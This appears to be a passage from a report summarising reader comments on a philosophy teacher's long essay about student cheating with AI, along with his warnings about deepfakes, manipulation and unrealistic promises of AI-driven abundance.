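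Zach Thornton doubted that a long essay would change anyone's behaviour, since the students most likely to cheat wouldn't read it. Lin answered that those students would ignore a short lecture too, and that he gives a quiz and a writing assignment on the reading. A commenter called Jean objected that 12,000 words might suggest to students that the case against cheating is complicated and therefore open to debate. Lin replied that it is complicated, since otherwise three years of simple explanations would have worked. But students may cheat because it is easy rather than because they misunderstand the rule, in which case a better explanation won't help much.

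Another commenter, Matt, feared that philosophers who ban AI may be on the wrong side of history and asked for at least an occasional "sandbox" in which classes could use it. David Wallace thought nobody needed a long-term position yet. He reasoned that either AI will level off and teachers will learn to handle it, or it will keep developing exponentially and questions about undergraduate classes will look quaint, assuming people survive to ask them.

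Lin warns his students about near-term, political dangers of AI. People who no longer read or think for themselves are easier to manipulate, and bad actors can do so with deepfakes and chatbots that make conspiracy theories sound plausible. He is also sceptical of promises that AI will bring abundance and leisure, partly because they often come from the companies selling it. Even if AI did create the wealth, governments would have to redistribute it, and he expects many Americans to reject a universal basic income as socialism. The sources consulted contain no statement by Lin on superintelligence or extinction risk.
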